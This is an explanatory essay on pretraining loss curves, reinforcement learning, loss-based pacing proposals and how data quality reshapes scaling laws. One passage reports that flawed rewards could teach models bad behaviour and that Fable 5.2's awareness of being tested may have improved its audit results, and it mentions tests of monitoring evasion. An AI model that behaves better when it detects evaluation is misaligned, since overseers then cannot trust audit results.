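Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, though less sharply. From Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) to Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250), loss fell by about 0.020 a year. Over the next seven months, counting the unreleased November model, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year.

The low numbers in Anthropic's column do not mean that its models predict text better than OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, and some codebases are more repetitive than others. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) adds that the units also differ, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. For example, a loss of 0.9 nats per token equals about 0.26 nats per character if the average token has 3.5 characters. GPT-6.2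 Astra and Fable 5.2 are only three points apart in capability, though one model's loss is more than three times the other's. The capability comparison is also approximate, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

Both companies plotted loss against time, so neither record is a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that he would still like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. A lower loss in a later model may come from more compute, better algorithms, more text or better text, and the charts do not separate these causes.

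### GPT-4o, o3 and reinforcement learning

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's scores for OpenAI's reasoning models are close to those in Epoch AI's public index, which lists o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training gained about six points a year. At that pace, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o.

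Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to good results more likely. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits the method with dramatic improvements in solving hard mathematics problems and doing software work. According to Raschka, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and later training gives it access to that knowledge.

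None of this can change the recorded loss, which describes the model before reinforcement learning begins. The loss also doesn't measure how well a model works through a problem in writing before answering, a skill that reasoning models depend on. A model asked for 17 × 24 may give 408 a low probability as the next token, yet reach it reliably after writing down 340 and 68. The model can't write such notes when it is scored on held-out text. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI states that this kind of reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

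GPT-4.5 gives an idea of what better pretraining achieved over the same period. OpenAI trained it with about ten times the pretraining compute of its predecessor. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was ten points higher. At that rate, matching o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o would have required loss to fall by about 0.06, which would have taken nearly three years at OpenAI's pace before 2026. This rate is uncertain because it comes from only two models. But o3 outscored GPT-4.5 by 12 points despite having a higher loss, so a forecast from loss alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

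The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 may not come entirely from reinforcement learning, because o3, as a reasoning model, also uses more computation for each answer, and OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training. But the Claude models show a similar pattern. The three Sonnet models have the same loss, yet their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

Scores also do not rise at a steady rate as loss falls. Fable 5.1 had a loss 0.002 lower than Fable 5 and scored 4.7 points higher. Fable 5.2 had a loss 0.011 lower than Fable 5.1 and scored 4.8 points higher. Opus 5.5 outscored the unreleased August model despite a higher loss.

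The two measures have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI notes that an earlier acceleration in its index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. In 2026, METR found, as 机器之心 reports it, that OpenAI's loss was falling about 4 to 10 times as fast as before, without a comparable acceleration in the index.

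Better pretraining still matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear formula using each base model's loss and each model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in capability scores. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open models improved overall (13.3 points a year).

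The release date in this formula stands for everything besides the base model's loss that improved over time, including reinforcement learning. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result carries over to closed models such as GPT and Claude. If it does, a forecast that uses a fixed conversion from loss to scores would be off by roughly seven more points each year.

### Kaplan's reasons for using more than loss

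The two companies published their records during a debate about how to slow AI development. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A single number that summarises broad ability is attractive for this purpose because it does not saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

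Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, first because it does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not pay for a low loss and would hardly notice. Developers could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or leave the test text in a format unlike the training text. To lower a capability score, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe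 a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and a single such token in the test text would make its average loss infinite. They add that it may be unclear whether using an unusual tokenizer or a new training objective counts as cheating.

His last reason is about safety. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies might put heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, and flaws in the rewards could then teach those models bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower misalignment score is better, its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its behaviour during the audit.

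The first objection matters most to a developer that only wants to forecast its own next model, because such a developer has no motive to distort its measurements. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal, so he and Kaplan differ mainly over how much weight to give loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

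Even among base models, nobody can reliably say which abilities come with which loss. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

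### The effect of changing the text

The choice of validation text can affect the apparent trend. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, while recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. If a company doubles the share of code in its training data, loss on held-out code will probably fall faster than loss on other writing. A forecaster who reads that fall as a general improvement will overestimate performance on tasks that have little to do with programming. Raschka suggests that some pretraining gains may come from working out how much code to include.

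Ivanov's study measured each base model's loss on nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three groups were closely correlated, and the choice of group made little difference to the estimated progress at constant loss. Individual datasets agreed less consistently, which is a reason not to rely on a single narrow one. The models were open, so the result does not show whether OpenAI's loss would have fallen as sharply in 2026 on other kinds of text.

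Mowshowitz also doubts OpenAI's chart because the company acknowledges that its held-out set is small and because it changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A new tokenizer splits the same text into a different number of tokens, so the loss per token can change even if the model predicts the text equally well. Ivanov avoided this problem by converting all the losses to a scale that does not depend on the tokenizer.

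A change in the training text is harder to correct for, because the relationship between loss and ability may shift. Suppose a developer fits a curve that predicts exam scores from loss, using models trained on ordinary web pages, and then switches to a corpus with many more textbooks. A new model could have the same loss on web text as an old one but score higher on the exam, because its training text covered the exam subjects much more thoroughly. The old curve would then underestimate its score. The developer would have to train several small models on the new corpus, test them, and refit the curve.

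## How the curves became a case for larger training sets

The 2020 scaling law gave developers little reason to collect as much text as possible, although scaling laws have a reputation as an argument for doing so. Kaplan and colleagues recommended "training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data". Text became the scarce resource only with the 2022 law. The strongest claims for dataset size over quality came from a neighbouring field, training models on images and captions.

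### From 300 billion tokens to 36 trillion

For about two years, developers built models roughly in line with the 2020 law. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on slightly less text.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
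| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3, smallest | 2024 | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen3, 32B version | 2025 | 32 billion | about 36 trillion | about 1,100 |

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the early pattern to the 2020 law, and their own law implied that this pattern had wasted a great deal of compute. By their first estimate, a model with one trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. This projected requirement was "far beyond what is currently used to train large models", so they called for "an increased focus on dataset scaling". They also asked developers to collect the additional text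 responsibly and inspect it more closely, because a larger crawl contains more toxic language and private information even if the proportion stays the same.

Since then, the largest disclosed training sets have mostly come from companies that release their models' weights, such as Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). Meta said the training data for its 2025 Llama 4 models exceeded 30 trillion tokens, including images and video. OpenAI published no token count for GPT-4. The disclosed token count grew 120-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Qwen3, or about 2.6-fold a year.

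### Why developers train past the compute-optimal point

The smallest Llama 3 model received nearly 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the 2022 law prescribes. Following that law gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but the law leaves out inference, the compute used to run the model after training. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model half the size needs about half as much compute to run. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), Meta's researchers stressed inference compute in 2023 as a reason to train small models on more text than the law prescribes.

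In a rough calculation using the corrected constants of the 2022 law, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974, and smaller models can reach the same loss if they train on more text.

| Parameters | Tokens needed for the same predicted loss | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 |

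Matching Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size takes 30% more training compute but saves 70 billion operations on every token the model later processes. The saving offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular chatbot could plausibly exceed. Halving the model again would require eight times as much text as the half-size model needed. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough to match Chinchilla, because the loss due to model size alone would exceed Chinchilla's total loss above the irreducible minimum.

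*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) extends the 2022 law to account for inference and finds that the best model is smaller and trained for longer as expected use approaches the size of the training set. In its experiments, models kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But the usual way of fitting the law overestimated the gain from additional text in extremely long runs, so the 29 trillion tokens in the table may be too few. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) also reports that fitting a law that accounts for inference required runs past the compute-optimal point.

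*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as "deliberately overtrained". The word can mislead because their loss is still falling when training ends. Developers who overtrain pay for extra training to save on inference, and need far more text than the compute-optimal rule would require.

### The claim that scale makes up for noise

None of this implies that the additional text can be of lower quality. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) came closer to saying so. It introduced ALIGN, a Google model that learns to match images with captions. The model was trained on images paired with their alt-text, the short description a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. An earlier dataset, Conceptual Captions, contained about three million such pairs after heavy cleaning.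 Jia and colleagues dropped most of the cleaning steps and kept 1.8 billion. They wrote that "we trade quality for scale", and that "the scale of our corpus can make up for its noise".

They tested the claim by training one kind of model on the cleaned set and on random samples of their own. The first two columns of scores below show the percentage of times the model ranked the right caption, or the right image, first. The last shows the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour in ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs, belonged to the same category.

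| Training pairs | Right caption | Right image | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million, cleaned | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
| 3 million, noisy | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| 6 million, noisy | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| 12 million, noisy | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |

At equal size, the cleaned set scored more than twice as high as the noisy set on both matching tests. Interpolating between the table's rows gives a estimate of roughly seven to nine million noisy pairs to match the cleaned set's scores, so a clean pair was worth two or three noisy ones. There were 600 times as many noisy pairs available, more than enough to make up for their lower quality.

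But Jia and colleagues did not compare their 1.8 billion pairs with a carefully chosen subset of them, and a developer would need that comparison before giving up curation at that scale. The benefit of adding data had also begun to shrink. Going from a tenth of the data to all of it raised the caption score from 52.0 to 55.4 for a large model and only from 36.7 to 37.4 for a small one.

A scaling law can support the claim when errors are random. The formula of Subramanyam and colleagues divides the data term by a power of Q, the cleanness of the data, so a developer can offset a lower Q by multiplying the amount of data, D, by (1/Q)^(γ/β). If one caption in ten is wrong, and the wrong captions for pictures of dogs are scattered over thousands of other words, "dog" will still stand out once there are enough pictures.

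Systematic errors do not cancel in this way. If most web photographs captioned "doctor" show men, a billion more pairs from the same web will teach the model that proportion more exactly. Jia and colleagues wrote that "data balancing efforts may be required to prevent reinforcing stereotypes". The scaling law also gives no reason to choose noisy data when an equally large clean set is available.

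### LAION's reasons for building larger datasets

LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, cited the laws explicitly. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) presented 400 million image-text pairs taken from Common Crawl. They argued in the introduction that more data alone often improves a model, and that with larger models and more compute, "scaling laws suggest further increase in generalization and transfer performance", as long as a shortage of data does not hold the model back. They cited the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues, among other works, for this.

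That law only weakly supports building a collection of captioned images. Kaplan and colleagues measured next-token loss on web pages that Reddit users had selected, and left open which of their results would hold for other kinds of data. LAION's researchers also cited work on images, but their main stated purpose was to provide access to such data, because companies had trained models on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs and released none of the datasets.

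The successor had 5.85 billion pairs. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained the same model on 400 million pairs and on the 2.3 billion English ones to test the value of size. Both runs processed 34 billion images, so the smaller set was repeated about 85 times and the larger one about 15 times. Accuracy on ImageNet was 73.9% with the smaller set and 75.4% with the larger, a modest gain that may come partly from the lower repetition.

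Another comparison in the same study suggests that selection mattered too. OpenAI had trained its image-text model, CLIP, on 400 million private pairs. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for captions matching about 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each, which kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones. The largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.6% on ImageNet. The same design scored 72.8% with LAION's 400 million pairs and 75.2% with its 2.3 billion, so LAION needed nearly six times as many pairs to come close. With a smaller model, however, LAION's larger set gave a score of 65.7%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's. Differences in training may have affected these results, but the results fit the idea that a much larger dataset can partly make up for less selection.

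### The critics' charge and the record of filtering

Diaz and Madaio (2023) write in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that people have used the laws "to justify the collection of ever-larger datasets", and give C4, the cleaned version of Common Crawl, as their example. But Google researchers introduced C4 in October 2019, three months before Kaplan and colleagues published their law in January 2020, so only earlier work on scaling could have influenced them. LAION-400M and the 2022 call for larger datasets would have been better examples.

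Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues make a broader charge in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023). They describe a belief that "scale is all you need". They say large companies spread this belief and open projects such as LAION adopted it. They trace it to "vague" laws about dataset size and to experiments like the one on ALIGN, which they say nobody had repeated elsewhere.

The LAION-400M paper supports the critics on the first point. The ALIGN paper supports them less clearly, because Jia and colleagues ran their own experiment to defend accepting noisier data in exchange for a larger training set, and the phrase "scale beats noise" comes from the critics.

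When Birhane and colleagues looked for the law that had inspired practitioners, they kept finding a sketch published in 2017 by researchers at the Chinese company Baidu. The sketch shows error falling slowly at first, then along a power law, and finally levelling off at a floor. The Baidu researchers listed mislabelled data among the causes of that floor, so they already recognised that poor data could limit the gains from scale.

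Birhane and colleagues also found that LAION had loosened the filter on its image-caption pairs, which may have put size ahead of quality. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains that the filter, CLIP, converts each image and caption into a list of numbers and scores how similar the two lists are. For LAION-400M, the builders dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they had chosen after looking at examples. For the English part of LAION-5B, they lowered it to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues guess that LAION wanted to pass five billion pairs, but LAION had said earlier that 0.28 also seemed acceptable in many cases.

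With the lower threshold, the filter still removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. LAION also discarded very short captions, tiny images and suspected illegal material. It labelled most other offensive images instead of deleting them, so that researchers could study them, and advised against using the dataset in products without careful checks. Even Jia and colleagues removed pornography, captions shared by more than ten images and text full of rare strings.

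Developers of language models filtered at least as heavily. For GPT-3, OpenAI reported cutting 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, little more than 1%. DeepMind reported that successive stages of cleaning its web text improved the performance of models trained on it, and Meta trained classifiers to pick out high-quality pages for Llama 3. These companies wanted more text, but they were selective about it. However, their filters mostly targeted cleanness and information value. LAION's main filter measures how well an image and its caption match, which is no evidence that the caption is fair or harmless.

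### How much public text remains

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that there are around 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text. They counted only text good enough for training and adjusted the total to allow for training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The estimate includes text that developers have already used.

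The researchers expected training sets to reach the size of the stock of text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or earlier if developers heavily overtrained their models. In 2022, they had first forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) attributes the later date partly to new techniques that let developers make better use of the same data, sometimes by training on it several times.

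Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about an eighth of the central estimate, but more than a third of the lower bound. At the growth rate since GPT-3, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027. A compute-optimal run of 10²⁶ operations would need far less, about 19 trillion tokens by the first 2022 estimate. A developer who spent the same compute on a model a tenth of the optimal size, to make it cheaper to run, would need ten times as many tokens, nearly 190 trillion.

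Some prominent figures have said the supply is already gone. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* cites Elon Musk's claim that AI developers have exhausted all human data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on private access to data, disagrees and notes that almost all of these models have relied on the public web. The 300 trillion tokens likewise exclude private messages, company records and text written by AI.

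Villalobos and colleagues suggest three ways to keep improving models once public text stops growing: generating synthetic data, transferring what models learn from subjects with plentiful data to subjects with less, and learning more from each token. A developer who accepts worse pages also has more text left, but a token from those pages may lower the loss by less than the curve for better text predicts.

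## Experiments that clean, filter or rewrite the text

The effect of poorer text depends on which part of the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β it changes. Suppose β is 0.40 for clean text. If poorer text doubles B, a model needs 5.7 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, whatever the size of the training set. If it lowers β to 0.36, the model needs 10 times as many tokens to match 1 billion clean tokens, and 22 times as many to match 1 trillion. If it raises E, adding more tokens cannot remove that increase in loss.

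### Why the exponent might depend on the text

One explanation of the exponents is geometric. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but most differences between such photographs come from a few things, such as angle, lighting and expression. The number of independent ways the data vary is called their intrinsic dimension, d, and the space of possibilities is called the data manifold. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network divides this manifold into small cells and makes a simple approximation within each one.

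Halving the width of every cell takes 2^d times as many cells, which is four times as many if d is 2. Sharma and Kaplan assume that the number of cells is proportional to the number of parameters. Within each cell, the network approximates a smooth curve with a flat surface, and the gap between the two shrinks with the square of the cell's width. The loss grows with the square of that gap, so it shrinks with the fourth power of the width. Halving the width therefore divides the loss by 16 and takes 2^d times as many parameters, which makes α equal to 4/d. At d = 8, α is 0.5.

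The prediction held closely when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks with between 2 and 19 inputs, where they could control d. It was less accurate for language. The exponent of 0.076 in the 2020 law implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Tokens from a single passage gave only about 7, so one number may not describe the structure of text. Strictly, the theory requires only that α be at least 4/d, and 0.076 meets that condition. But the 2020 law has no floor on the loss. The corrected 2022 law has one, and its α of about 0.35 implies only about 11 dimensions, even further from the measurement.

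In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data. If the training examples are scattered over the manifold, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data should also be inversely proportional to d. (They derive a different exponent, exactly 1, for a fixed-size model with far more data than it needs.) In their experiments on labelled photographs, merging 100 categories into fewer, broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, but adding random noise to the images changed it strongly. So the exponent seems to depend on the inputs, including how noisy they are.

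Marcus Hutter, and later Eric Michaud and colleagues, developed another explanation based on frequency. According to Zipf's law, word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. Suppose the same is true of everything a model has to learn, from spelling rules to facts, and that the kth most common pattern occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model with room for the n most common patterns makes errors on all the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is proportional to 1/n^a. If n grows in proportion to model size, N, then the scaling exponent for N is a.

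For data, the limit is how often each pattern appears. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a pattern, n grows only as D^(1/(1+a)), because each further pattern is rarer than the last. The exponent for data is then a/(1+a). If a is 0.5, the exponents would be 0.5 for model size and 0.33 for data.

### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether scaling laws require a power law in the data. They joined about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a random neighbour. They then trained small transformers to predict the next point. The sequences contained no power law, but the loss still followed one, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Scaling laws can therefore arise without Zipf's law,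 although it may help to set the exponents for real text.

They also trained models on text of increasing complexity. The simplest came from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. Transformers with one and two layers generated the next two kinds, and the most complex was real web text filtered for educational value.

| Source of the training text | Estimated floor (nats) | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
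|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for model size falls by almost half, and nearly all of the drop occurs between the bigram text and the one-layer text. The exponent for data barely changes. A steep curve does not prove that the text is good, since bigram text has the highest exponents in the table but is nonsense to a human reader. Its exponents are high because a model has little to learn from it beyond which tokens follow which.

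The exponent depends on how the model is set up and trained as well as on the text. On the same web text, Barkeshli and colleagues got an average exponent for model size of about 0.5 with one scheme for setting a network's initial values and learning rates, and about 0.35 with the standard scheme. They call this evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once.

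### Twenty-three versions of one web crawl

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurements of how cleaning text changes a scaling law, in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They started with about 3 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl and made 23 versions of it, a collection they call QualityPajama. They used filters to make 14 of the versions. Some filters removed offensive pages, duplicates, or junk such as placeholder text and stray code. Others sorted pages by sentence length or by PageRank, a score based on the links that point to a page. For the other nine versions, a seven-billion-parameter language model rewrote pages as encyclopedia-style articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. Some of these nine mix rewritten text with the original.

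They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 100 million to 200 billion tokens. No run repeated any training data. Each version has its own held-out text, so they measured every model's loss on the same outside texts, including books, patents, medical abstracts and Wikipedia, as well as on unfiltered Common Crawl. They then fitted the 2022 formula to each version separately. The table gives one set of fitted values for four versions, each made from the one above it.

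| Version | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Without offensive pages | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Also without junk | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Also without exact duplicates | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Every constant changes, but not all in the same direction. Removing offensive pages raises α, which helps larger models, but it also raises A, which increases the loss. It lowers both B and β. Ardalani and colleagues found that these pairs move together across the filtered versions, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β, and they describe this as a tension between the parts of the law. Some of the correlation may come from the fitting. A is the value of the model-size term for a model with one parameter, but the smallest model in the study had more than 100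 million. If noise in the results tilts the fitted line slightly, its steepness and its value at one parameter will rise or fall together.

The values of E are hard to believe. A floor of 0.05 nats would mean that an ideal model typically gives the right token a probability of 95%, and English is not that predictable. Ardalani and colleagues tested the standard fit on 299 pairings of training and test text, and it put E below 0.1 in 59% of them. The fit failed most often where the test text differed most from the training text, or where there were few large runs to show the curve flattening. In the rewriting experiments, some of which used up to 200 billion tokens, the fitted floors for the question-and-answer versions were much more plausible, at between 1.41 and 1.53.

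They then added a penalty that pulled E toward a value calculated from word frequencies. This cut the share of near-zero floors from 59% to 3.3%, but the versions still had systematically different constants. This is fairly strong evidence that cleaning changes the whole law, although the individual numbers in the table are not reliable.

The law also depends on the test text. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked the filtered versions by any one constant, the rankings for different test texts agreed only moderately, with average correlations between 0.32 and 0.46. The best filter for patents may therefore not be the best for novels. Rankings of the rewritten versions agreed much better, with correlations of 0.76 or higher for every constant except E.

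### Where the theories went wrong

Neither theory of the exponent covers data quality, but Ardalani and colleagues worked out what each would imply about it. Garbled text adds meaningless variation, so removing it should lower the dimension of the manifold and raise the exponents. Removing duplicates should spread the data over more of the manifold and lower the exponents. On the frequency account, removing duplicates should make common tokens less dominant and flatten the Zipf curve, while rewriting should remove rare patterns and steepen it.

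The prediction about garbled text failed. When Ardalani and colleagues removed junk, α fell from 0.44 to 0.39 and β fell slightly. The result for duplicates is less clear. Removing them lowered α from 0.39 to 0.34, as the manifold account predicts. The paper says that α rose again after deduplication, but it compares the deduplicated text with a version filtered by PageRank, not with the text from which the duplicates were removed. β falls from 0.17 to 0.16 in the table above, but rises from 0.19 to 0.21 in another set of fits in the same paper.

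The frequency explanation fit the results less well. Deduplication made the Zipf curve steeper, not flatter. Removing exact copies raised its exponent from 1.09 to 1.16, and removing near copies as well raised it to about 1.39. Across 12 filtered versions, the Zipf exponent had a correlation of −0.37 with α and almost none with β. For example, one deduplicated version and the version with low PageRank scores both had a Zipf exponent of 1.39, but β was 0.24 for the first and 0.18 for the second. Doubling the data would therefore shrink the data term by 15% in the first case and 12% in the second.

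These tests counted single tokens. Michaud's version of the theory concerns larger patterns, such as skills and facts, whose frequencies could change in ways that a token count misses. Ardalani and colleagues allow for this possibility. But a developer can't use the theory to choose a filter until someone can measure those frequencies in a web crawl.

### Crossovers and long projections

If two versions of a text have different scaling exponents, the one that performs better at small scale may perform worse at large scale. Ardalani and colleagues found that their fitted curves often cross, and they warn developers against choosing a dataset based only on small experiments. The best version also depended on whether compute, data or model size was the limit.

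The table of constants shows how the two curves can cross and how uncertain the crossing point is. The deduplicated text has a much smaller B than the starting text, so its data term is lower at first. The starting text has a larger β, so its data term shrinks by a larger factor with each doubling of tokens. If both had the same floor and unlimited parameters, the starting text would overtake somewhere between 3 trillion and 300 trillion tokens. The range is so wide only because the paper rounds one exponent to two decimals. With the printed floors of 0.05 and 0.35, the curves never cross.

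The study projects that at the compute budget of the largest Llama 3.1 model (about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations), the best number of parameters differs by up to 14 times between versions and the best number of tokens by up to 13 times. The best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore differs by up to 182 times. That budget is nearly 20,000 times the compute of the study's largest possible run on filtered text (8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens), and nobody has trained models to check the 182-fold difference.

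The underlying difference in growth rates is easier to test. According to the fits, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.48 on the starting text and as C^0.30 after the offensive pages are removed. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer would make the model 27 times as large in the first case and 8 times as large in the second. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from three datasets that the even split hardly depends on the text. If Ardalani and colleagues are right, that conclusion does not extend to filtered web text.

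The reported gains from deduplication are also projections. To find near copies, Ardalani and colleagues compared pages by their pairs of neighbouring words. They grouped pages that overlapped by more than a threshold and kept the page with the lowest perplexity from each group. Removing only exact copies left 83% of the data and, on the projected curves, reached the same loss with a hundredth of the compute. A 70% threshold needed about a third of the compute of a 90% threshold, a tenth of the compute of exact deduplication, and a 300th of the compute of no deduplication.

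These ratios are inconsistent, since savings of 100 times and 10 times would multiply to 1,000, not 300. They may come from different points on the curves, and they depend partly on the doubtful floors, which were 0.50 before deduplication and 0.05 after it. If the duplicates had been useless but harmless, removing 17% of the data would have been worth about 1.2 times as many tokens, so a 100-fold saving would mean that the duplicates did harm. Deduplication clearly helped in these experiments, but how much it would help at the scale of a commercial model is unknown.

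Some other filters had little effect. Pages with high PageRank scores gave better results than pages with low ones, but a dataset of only high-scoring pages was no better than the unfiltered baseline. Pages missing from the PageRank table gave better results than the baseline, probably because they were newer. Mixtures of rewritten and original text worked better than either kind alone, and the best proportion changed with scale.

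None of these comparisons accounts for the text that filtering discards. Ardalani and colleagues began with 3 trillion tokens so that even the strictest filter, which kept about 1%, would leave enough to compare versions at equal numbers of tokens. A developer who has already collected most of the public web can't replace the other 99%, and has to weigh the benefit of better tokens against having far fewer of them.

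### A law with a term for corruption

The quality-aware law of Subramanyam and colleagues makes that trade-off simple to calculate:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Data cleanness, Q, appears only in the data term, so the exponents and the floor stay the same as the text gets worse. To estimate γ, the researchers trained models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4 at seven levels of Q from 1.0 down to 0.5. They ran each combination three times, for 63 runs. Another 63 runs used English–German translation, with up to 2 million sentence pairs.

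For language modelling, one of the two fitting methods gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. Offsetting a lower Q takes (1/Q)^(γ/β) times as many tokens, so at Q = 0.5 a developer needs 2.02 times as many as at Q = 1. For translation, where β is 0.250 and γ is 0.173, the factor is 1.62.

| Quality of the data (Q) | Data needed for language modelling | Data needed for translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
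| 0.9 | 1.11 times | 1.08 times |
| 0.75 | 1.34 times | 1.22 times |
| 0.5 | 2.02 times | 1.62 times |

So 20 billion tokens at half quality are worth about 10 billion clean ones. Subramanyam and colleagues set quality, Q, by the share of text samples they left untouched. In each of the other samples, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones, so at Q = 0.5 three-quarters of all tokens are still original. The damaged samples add almost nothing, even though half of their tokens are original.

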